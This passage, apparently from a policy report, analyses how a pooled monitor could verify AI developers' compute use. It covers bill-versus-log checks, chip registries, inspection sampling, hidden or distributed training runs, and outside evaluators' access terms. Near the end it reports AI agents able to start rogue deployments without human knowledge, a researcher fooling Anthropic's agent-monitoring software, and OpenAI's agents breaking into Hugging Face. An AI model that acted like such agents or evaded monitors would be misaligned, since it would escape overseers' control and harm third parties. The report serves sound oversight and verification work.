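| Developer B | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| Idle | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 160 |

In either false account, A's auditor would see a log and a bill that agree at 60 million GPU-hours. A pooled monitor with B's log would notice if the operator claimed to have sold B 92 million GPU-hours, because B recorded only 80 million. The other false account would be harder to expose, but the operator would have to claim that its chips were idle 12.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and the monitor could look for physical evidence that they were.

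The more customers an operator has in the pool, the harder it is to hide missing hours by attributing them to another customer. But the monitor also needs to be sure of the operator's total capacity, which it might check against chip makers' sales. And the comparison fails if the customer to whom the hours are attributed takes part in the deception or isn't in the pool.

### Developers that run their own data centres

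A developer that runs its own data centres, as Google does, produces both the log and the record of chip time, so agreement between the two is much weaker evidence. Heim and colleagues warn that such a firm has unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because rapid AI progress benefits both sides of the business.

They have the same concern about firms that are legally separate but financially close, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon. An invoice between two such firms is still useful because a false figure would have to get past each firm's own accountants and staff. But the monitor should give it less weight than a bill from a supplier with no stake in the developer's success.

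Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections by the regulator, whistleblower protection, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They would also require providers to record their internal use, so that a company could not avoid the rules by failing to list itself as a customer. The monitor can still check the chip maker's sales records and the electricity company's meter readings.

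Sometimes the counterpart record belongs to a competitor. Lifland notes that a developer under a limit on its own research might use another company's publicly available models to do some of that research. The work would run on the other company's chips, and that company would correctly log it as serving a customer. The work would not appear in the first developer's compute account. A separate auditor at either company could easily miss the connection, whereas a pooled monitor could search each developer's customer list for the other developers. The search would depend on the same customer identification as before, since the research team might buy access through an intermediary.

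### Chips counted twice

Combining inventories can count the same chips twice, a problem that separate audits do not have. If a developer rents 100,000 chips from an operator, both may correctly include those chips in their inventories. A monitor that added the inventories together would count 200,000 chips. Over 90 days, it would expect 432 million GPU-hours of work from hardware that can supply only 216 million. Even if the developer accounted for every hour, half the expected total would appear unexplained.

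If both firms list serial numbers, the monitor can avoid counting the same chip twice. For example, if one inventory has 100,000 chips, another has 60,000, and 20,000 serial numbers appear in both, there are 140,000 different chips. The monitor can then decide which firm should account for the shared ones. Without serial numbers, it would have to work out the overlap from rental contracts.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory that would list the owner of every advanced AI chip from the time it left the factory. Owners would report sales and damaged chips to keep the directory current, and inspectors would check random samples of chips against it. A chip's serial number is often built into the chip, so an inspector can read it electronically as well as from the label.

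*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a similar registry run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The bureau already has export licence applications and shipping declarations, but these show how many chips a customer has been sent in total, not how many it has now. The bureau's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only one class of approved foreign data centres has to keep such logs and report to the bureau twice a year.

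Double counting can also be deliberate. An owner that has secretly moved some of its chips could borrow replacements from another company for an inspection. Each company's auditor would then count the expected number of chips. If the auditors compared serial numbers, they would find that some chips had been counted at both companies.

In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers that had already left. Comparing inventories might not have exposed the swap, because the copied numbers would appear twice only if whoever had the real servers also reported them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using serial numbers as a first screen, then verifying the identity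 of a sample of working chips with a cryptographic key stored in the hardware.

Chips can also be counted twice when companies report on different dates. If one company reports its inventory on 1 March and sells 10,000 chips on 10 March, and the buyer reports on 31 March, both lists will include those chips although neither company has made a mistake. A common reporting date would prevent this. To guard against deliberate borrowing, the monitor would need to count the chips at all the relevant sites on the same day, so that no chip could be present at two counts.

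Simultaneous counts are expensive because 40 sites would need 40 teams. Scher and Thiergart describe a less demanding arrangement in which inspectors count the chips once, then install cameras to make sure that none leave. Another option is to ask owners at short notice to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, with delivery to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A pooled monitor could send these requests to every owner at once.

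Removing the chips should not be very disruptive, because data centres already replace faulty ones. The operator of one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substituted chip.

### Choosing which sites to inspect

Combining developers' site lists does very little to help random inspections find violations. Suppose four developers have ten sites each, one of the 40 sites hosts an undeclared training run, and an inspector who visits that site will always discover the run. If four separate auditors each inspect two sites at random, the auditor assigned to the developer with the undeclared run has a 2 in 10 chance of choosing the right site. A pooled monitor that inspects eight of the 40 sites at random has an 8 in 40 chance, which is also 20 percent.

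Now suppose that one developer has undeclared training at three of its ten sites. Its separate auditor makes two visits. The first has a 7 in 10 chance of missing all three sites, and the second then has a 6 in 9 chance. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) = 53 percent

The pooled monitor's eight random visits are less evenly spread. By chance, it may visit the guilty developer four times or not at all. Its probability of finding at least one of the three sites is

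1 − (32 × 31 × 30) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 50 percent

Separate audits do slightly better because they guarantee two visits to every developer. If the three sites belonged to three different developers, the separate auditors' chance would fall to 49 percent, while the pooled monitor's would stay at 50 percent. These differences are too small to justify choosing one system over the other.

A single random draw from all sites does have an advantage when developers differ in size and separate auditors don't adjust their visits to match. If one developer had 25 of the 40 sites and the other three had five each, two visits per developer would give an 8 percent chance of finding an undeclared run at a particular site of the large developer and a 40 percent chance at a small one. Drawing the same eight visits at random from all 40 sites would make the chance 20 percent everywhere. But separate auditors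 could get nearly the same result by visiting the large developer more often.

The real advantage of pooling is that the monitor can decide where to look after comparing the records. If an operator's bill does not match one developer's log, the monitor could make five of its eight visits to that developer and one to each of the others:

| Inspection plan | One hidden site | Three hidden sites at one developer |
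|---|---|---|
| Two visits to each developer | 20 percent | 53 percent |
| Eight visits chosen at random from all 40 sites | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Five visits to the right developer, one to each of the others | 50 percent | 92 percent |
| Five visits to the wrong developer, one to each of the others | 10 percent | 30 percent |

A wrong lead leaves the monitor worse off than no lead. With three hidden sites at one developer, the plan of five visits beats two visits each only if the mismatch points to the right developer more than about 38 percent of the time. A random guess among four developers would be right 25 percent of the time, so the evidence doesn't have to be very strong, but it has to be better than ordinary billing errors. A monitor should also keep some visits for developers whose records agree, because otherwise a company could avoid inspection by falsifying its records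 consistently.

Sampling individual chips follows a similar logic. In Shavit's proposed system, each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of an illegal run. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains such a fingerprint. The chance that s chips all fail to contain one is (1 − q)^s, so to catch the run with probability p, the inspectors need

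s ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

The value of q depends on the share of the fleet that the run used. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year from a fleet of 100,000 H100s to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. For a fleet of 10 million, they would need about 77,200, because the same run would occupy a much smaller fraction of the chips. For a run of about 10^26 FLOP, they would need only 60 chips from the smaller fleet and about 6,000 from the larger one.

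Shavit is concerned that several chip owners might each contribute a small part of their fleet to one forbidden run, perhaps on a government's orders. Suppose four companies, each with 100,000 chips, contributed equally to the run of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who examined only one of them, at the rate meant to give a 90 percent chance of detection, would have about a 44 percent chance of finding the run. Shavit proposes monitoring all the owners as if they were a single company.

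Pooling helps by making sure that inspectors examine everyone, not by making each sample more informative. Four auditors who each examined 771 chips a year would together have about the same 90 percent chance of detection as a pooled monitor who examined all 3,084. But they would still have to share their findings, because one auditor might find a fingerprint from what looked like a small, legal job, and only the others' evidence would show that it was part of a larger one.

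Global monitoring at this scale would require slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, which was about 280. Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The estimate assumes that chips can reliably save the fingerprints, which would require changes to their software and perhaps their hardware.

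### Estimating how many runs nobody recorded

When two sources each provide an incomplete list of training runs, a monitor can use the overlap to estimate how many runs are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one list, from operators' records, contains 40 large runs. A second list, from another source such as staff interviews, contains 30, and 24 runs appear on both.

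The second list includes 24 of the 40 runs on the first, or 60 percent. If it also includes 60 percent of all runs, then its 30 runs imply a total of 50:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different runs, so an estimated four are missing from both. With such small numbers, the estimate could easily be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from 46 to about 55.

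The monitor also has to recognise when two entries refer to the same run. If it failed to match two of the 24 pairs, the estimate would rise to about 55. Matching is particularly difficult for training, because one source might list a single run where another lists several stages, or the parts held by several operators.

The more serious problem is that the method assumes that being on one list makes a run neither more nor less likely to be on the other. A developer hiding a run would try to keep it off both. If there were ten such runs in addition to the 50 ordinary ones, the lists would still contain 40 and 30 runs, with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50. But 14 runs would be missing from both lists instead of four. The estimate would be the same however many runs were hidden this way.

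The estimate can also be too high. If one source mainly covers rented chips and the other mainly covers chips that developers own, few runs will appear on both lists even if nobody is hiding anything. With an overlap of 12 instead of 24, the estimate would double to 100. The monitor might then waste effort looking for runs that don't exist.

Two-list estimation is therefore better for measuring careless record-keeping than for detecting evasion. An estimate well above the number of known runs is a reason to look for what the sources missed, but a low estimate is poor evidence that no secret runs took place. The monitor could improve the method by choosing sources that a developer would find hard to evade at the same time. It would have to establish this from how the sources work, because it can't tell from the overlap between the lists.

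### Checks that share the same error

The same assumption of independence affects the value of combining several checks. Suppose that a monitor uses three checks, each of which misses 30 percent of undeclared runs. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a run with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

If all three checks rely on the same false log, however, they will miss the same 30 percent of runs. The second and third checks add nothing, although passing three checks would sound much more reassuring than passing one.

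Partial dependence between checks can greatly increase the chance that all of them miss a run. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases a false record defeats all three checks at once, while their remaining errors are independent. If each check still misses 30 percent of runs overall, the chance that all three miss a run is about 11 percent, four times as high as with full independence.

A pool can easily contain this kind of dependence. A developer's log might supply the GPU-hours for its compute account, the dates in its public report, and the figures it sends to a regulator. Agreement among these records would show only that the developer had copied the numbers correctly. An operator's bill is better evidence if the operator measured the chip time itself rather than accepting the customer's figures. Erben and colleagues say that comparing figures from different developers could increase reliability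 but would not provide complete assurance.

Pooling can introduce a shared error. If every developer has to use the same rate for converting one chip type to another, a mistake in that rate will affect all their accounts in the same direction. Separate auditors who each chose their own rate would disagree, and the disagreement might lead someone to find the mistake. The monitor can reduce this risk by keeping the original chip types and hours as well as the converted totals, and by having a second team recalculate a sample of the totals from the original data.

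For each check, the monitor should trace where the measurement came from and who could have altered it. It gains most by adding a check that draws on a different source. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a facility power meter to detect training without trusting the operator.

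## Compute outside the monitored group

A pooled monitor could account for every GPU-hour its members declared and still miss a large training run on undeclared chips. The chips might belong to a developer that refused to join, or sit in a data centre that a member or a government kept secret. A company might also rent chips abroad from an operator that shares no records with the monitor. Comparing operators' records can expose a run split among members, but not one that took place elsewhere.

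### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. Pool members have 8 million of them, all in large clusters, and the monitor has verified how 7.6 million of those were used. Outsiders have another 8 million in clusters of at least 3,200 chips, each large enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. The remaining 4 million are in smaller clusters.

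| Compute counted | H100-equivalents | Share the monitor has verified |
|---|---|---|
| Members' compute | 8 million | 95 percent |
| All clusters able to host the run | 16 million | 47.5 percent |
| All compute | 20 million | 38 percent |

The pool could accurately report 95 percent coverage of its members' compute while leaving more than half of the compute that could host the run unaccounted for. If the monitor accounted for every hour of its members' compute, its coverage of all compute that could host the run would rise only to 50 percent. If an outsider with a million chips in large clusters joined instead, and the monitor verified 95 percent of their use, that coverage would rise to 53 percent.

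The middle row also depends on how long a hidden run might last. About 800 chips could finish the same run in a year, so a monitor worried about slow runs would have to include many of the smaller clusters.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own much less and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

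A pool of leading developers would therefore leave out most chips, whereas a pool of the five largest owners could cover 71 percent. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 29 percent would still be more than 6 million.

Compute is also concentrated by country. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. These shares count chips by location, and their users may be in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), after the US barred sales of its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, demand grew in neighbouring countries, where data centres could rent the chips' computing time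 to those companies.

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and its April estimate was more than a third of all Chinese compute. The share is difficult to estimate partly because the tenants are hard to identify. For example, DayOne, which runs two large sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance.

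Rented compute can be easier to bring into a pool than a secret data centre, because either the tenant or the operator could supply the records. Three sites in Johor, run by DayOne and one other operator, have roughly 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. Those two companies could therefore supply records for nearly all of the known capacity, though not for any that Epoch has missed.

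### Comparing chips sold with chips declared

Because few companies make advanced AI chips, a monitor can start from the number sold and subtract every chip it can place:

missing chips = sold − in transit or storage − retired − declared

Outsiders without access to chip makers' sales records have to rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which draws on earnings commentary, analysts and media reports. A chip recorded as sold may also not be running yet, because the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

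These delays create large errors when sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If those chips took a month longer to install than the monitor expected, about 670,000 H100-equivalents would appear to be missing.

Retired chips add further uncertainty. A world stock of 22 million chips would lose about 99,000 a year at the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate of the small Nvidia fleet mentioned earlier. The monitor can't distinguish real failures from false reports unless owners hand over the broken chips or prove that they destroyed them.

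Smuggling is the best-studied source of missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) to China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. It started from publicly alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold.

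The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods drew on some of the same news reports. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling has come to light. Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, so the total number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from slightly more than the known number to ten times as many.

Reconciliation can work better for a single company. According to press reports cited by Epoch, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in under three days. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, but the smuggling allegation is unproven, and Epoch's model allows that none of the chips may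 have gone to China.

Customs records allow a similar check between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A monitor would still need to rule out that the gap comes from differences in how the two customs services classify and value goods.

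None of these totals is precise enough to reveal one hidden cluster. A cluster of 3,200 chips is about 0.015 percent of the world's stock, and the range of Epoch's smuggling estimate is wide enough to contain about 400 such clusters. Public records occasionally reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used sources including Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. But a private company's purchases need not appear in records like these.

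If chip makers gave the monitor serial numbers, as in Shavit's proposed chip directory, it could look for particular missing chips instead of estimating how many are missing. This would work well for new chips, but owners would first have to register the millions already in use.

### Finding large data centres

A monitor can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with public reports, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, then using satellite images, remote sensing and energy data to find unannounced clusters. Commercial satellite images are widely available, but electricity companies hold the most useful power data and may not share it with a foreign monitor.

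Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that frontier-scale data centres are too large and use too much power for developers to hide. An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts. A site with 3,200 would need about 4.5 megawatts, which is less than many factories use, and would be much easier to overlook.

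Public maps are far from complete even for large sites. Epoch's map of frontier data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

Governments have better sources, but these also have limits. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification, intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 percent. The essay suggests that compute will probably be easier to count than missiles, but it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5 percent of its compute to secret sites. Based on Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, that 5 percent would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to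 reach California's threshold in a month.

Scher and Thiergart recommend both kinds of search but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. The supply chain is narrow, so there are fewer places to monitor, and following a chip that was recorded when it left the factory is easier than finding an unknown building. They also note that export controls reduce the number of countries with large stocks of chips, and therefore the number of governments that would have to cooperate.

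### Duties on chip sellers and the limits of jurisdiction

Erben and colleagues propose that chip sellers disclose large transactions, which would give regulators a list of likely cluster owners. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 creates some such records. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s.

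The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one service across several buildings. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must obtain the foreign data centre's checks on its customers and be able to produce them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, suppliers must presume that a violation is taking place unless they can resolve the doubt. For shipments to US-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion, suppliers can file monthly reports instead of applying for a licence.

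A customer just below the threshold could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year at 40 percent utilisation. Larger users could also escape the rule, because it doesn't cover data centres in the US or customers from countries outside its list, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. It also applies only to chips subject to US export law. Epoch expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so this last gap is a small share of the world total, but it could still contain many large clusters.

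The disclosures go to the US Commerce Department, and a pooled monitor would need its permission to use them. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. A bill to give the department clearer authority over remote access has not become law.

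European regulators have less leverage because they need other governments' help to inspect most of the hardware. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. This may understate the problem because it counts buildings rather than their capacity. If 72 percent of recent AI compute is in the US and 10 percent is in China, at least 82 percent is outside Europe. Most chip sellers are also outside the EU.

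The AI Act can still impose duties on a foreign developer that offers its model in the EU, but a developer that never releases the model there might have no reason to contact European regulators. Erben and colleagues would reserve intrusive unilateral monitoring for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

### Training across distant sites

Looking for large buildings works best if a large training run needs one. In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step over very fast connections, which is easiest within a single site. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results, so the connections between groups can be much slower.

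*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends distinguishing training across several data centres from decentralised training, a distinction that is important for detection. Rahman cites a 2025 study of a hypothetical network of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Each site would average more than 400 megawatts, so a monitor could find them all by the usual methods. A run spread over many sites, each too small to notice, would be harder to detect.

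Published runs of that kind are still well below the legal thresholds. Ansari cites models of up to 10 billion parameters trained across continents. According to Rahman, the largest published run using the main family of low-communication methods by May 2026 was Covenant-72B, with about 73 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That amount of compute is about a twentieth of the European threshold.

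Rahman simulated how much further these methods could go. The strictest registration limit in any proposal he considered was the equivalent of 16 H100s. His simulation suggests that a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP using only sites below that limit, at about three times the cost of using one cluster. Sixteen H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers, so satellites and power data would probably not reveal them.

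Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for one of 10^26, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the computation. In the simulation, the larger run also produces a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman thinks this estimate is too pessimistic for some models, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use.

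These results extrapolate from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters, and Rahman warns that the exact figures are especially uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Still, they suggest that a monitor relying on the size of individual sites could already miss a run at the European threshold. Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

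Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to detect compute outside the monitored group. He has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and conventional intelligence work. Distributed training is inefficient, so a developer needs more chips for the same result, which makes it easier to detect missing chips through a registry. Chips could also report their approximate location by responding to signals from known servers, since a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. Scher and Thiergart caution that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

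### Reinforcement learning and small hidden shares

A hidden cluster can contribute to a training run much larger than its own chips could perform, because most of the work in reinforcement learning can be inference, and only a small share updates the model's parameters. If a developer ran that inference on its declared chips and passed it off as work for customers, the undeclared chips would only have to do the updates.

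Suppose the developer with one million H100-equivalents from the earlier accounting example hides 50,000 of them. On their own, these chips could perform just over 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the same as the 5 percent remainder there. If all the declared chips secretly contributed too, the total could be 20 times as large. This is an extreme case, since the developer would have no compute left for real customers, but it means a monitor can't judge the danger of a hidden site by its size alone.

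Checking the declared chips limits this risk even if the monitor never finds the hidden ones. If the monitor verified 95 percent of the work on the 950,000 declared chips, only 47,500 of them could contribute to the secret run, bringing its total compute to about twice what the hidden chips could supply alone. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists accounting for more than 95 percent of computation as one of three measures that would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms. When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no working demonstration that met this standard, but according to a later note, some of the measures would probably reach the prototype stage within months.

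## When developers withhold records

To verify how a developer used 95 percent of its declared chips, a monitor would need job logs, bills and inventories, most of which the developer controls. Where no law compels disclosure, the developer can withhold some records or refuse to take part. The closest precedent for a pool facing this problem is an early 2026 pilot in which the evaluator METR examined four competing companies through a common process.

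### METR's four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the ability and motive to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. A rogue deployment would be an undeclared workload, but the pilot did not measure the companies' compute use or look for unexplained chip-hours.

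Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the companies were progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

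The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not always note this in the text.

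A company could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

METR says it agreed to these terms, including the silent exit option, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This also influenced smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment. It stands by its conclusions and is willing to criticise companies that cooperate. In May 2026, for example, it published an unfavourable review of part of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026).

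More important for pooled monitoring, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A pooled monitor of compute could not avoid them.

Comparisons would have been difficult anyway, because METR did not have equal access to all four companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise. The other companies' software might have had the same weakness, but only Anthropic had given METR the chance to find it this way. A pooled monitor needs to correct for these differences in access so that the most open developer does not appear to be the worst.

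### How a silent exit changes the average

Suppose a pooled monitor audits four developers over 90 days, each with one million H100-equivalents. It cannot account for 2 percent of the compute at developer A, 3 percent at B, 4 percent at C and 15 percent at D, an average of 6 percent. If D leaves before publication, the monitor reports an average of 3 percent for the remaining three, even though no developer has changed how it uses its chips.

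When one of n developers leaves, the average changes by

(average of all n − result of the developer that left) ÷ (n − 1)

which here is (6 − 15) ÷ 3, or −3 percentage points. The effect is largest in small pools, and any pool of leading developers will be small. In this case the missing result is also the one that matters most. At 40 percent utilisation, 15 percent of D's compute comes to about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for four training runs above the Californian threshold.

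Departures would do less harm if they were unrelated to the results. If B had left because of a reorganisation, the average would have risen to 7 percent, but such errors would tend to cancel out over many audits. They do not cancel out if developers with bad results are the most likely to leave. Reporting the worst result instead of the average would have the same problem, since D's departure would lower that figure from 15 percent to 4 percent.

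METR did not publish an average, and there is no public evidence that any company left its pilot, but outsiders cannot check whether one did. METR's homepage lists Amazon alongside the four companies as a past partner in piloting risk assessments. Amazon may well have taken part in a separate pilot, and the listing is no evidence that it withdrew from this one, but an unannounced withdrawal would have left the same public record.

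The option to leave can affect the findings even if no company uses it. A monitor that wants to publish results for four companies has a reason to concede when one of them objects to a passage. METR does not describe any such bargain, but it says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

### The October 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Later that year, METR came much closer to the records a compute monitor would need. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's list of what it saw, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes figures for training compute in many areas and spending on inference by AI agents, along with about 15 staff interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic refused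 to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

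METR saw most of this evidence and could use it, but the redactions limited what everyone else could check. For example, METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but nobody outside can repeat the calculation without the compute figures. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A second opinion would have been especially useful here, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

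When a company puts sensitive evidence in a separate document, readers may not realize that anything is missing, as they would if they saw a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a non-public supplement to Anthropic's February risk report. The published report could look complete without the supplement, which included an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research.

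### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

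OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

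| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the assessor can disclose about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Redact or anonymise its information, or leave silently | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
| METR's October assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether conclusions depend on redacted evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Whether METR thinks the redactions were justified |
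| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Limit access and staff contacts, and request redactions | How redactions and refusals to confirm findings affect the conclusions |

Critics think OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company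 expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and says they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

None of these teams has the job of adding up compute, and their access terms would make it difficult. Anthropic excludes customer data, which an auditor would need to confirm that chips logged as serving customers were doing so. It also excludes model architecture. If that covers the number of parameters, an auditor could not estimate a run's size from the model and its data. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. The access OpenAI describes would let METR examine that run in depth, but it covers no others, so METR would learn little about undeclared runs.

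Even generous access is of limited use if assessors don't have time to read the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

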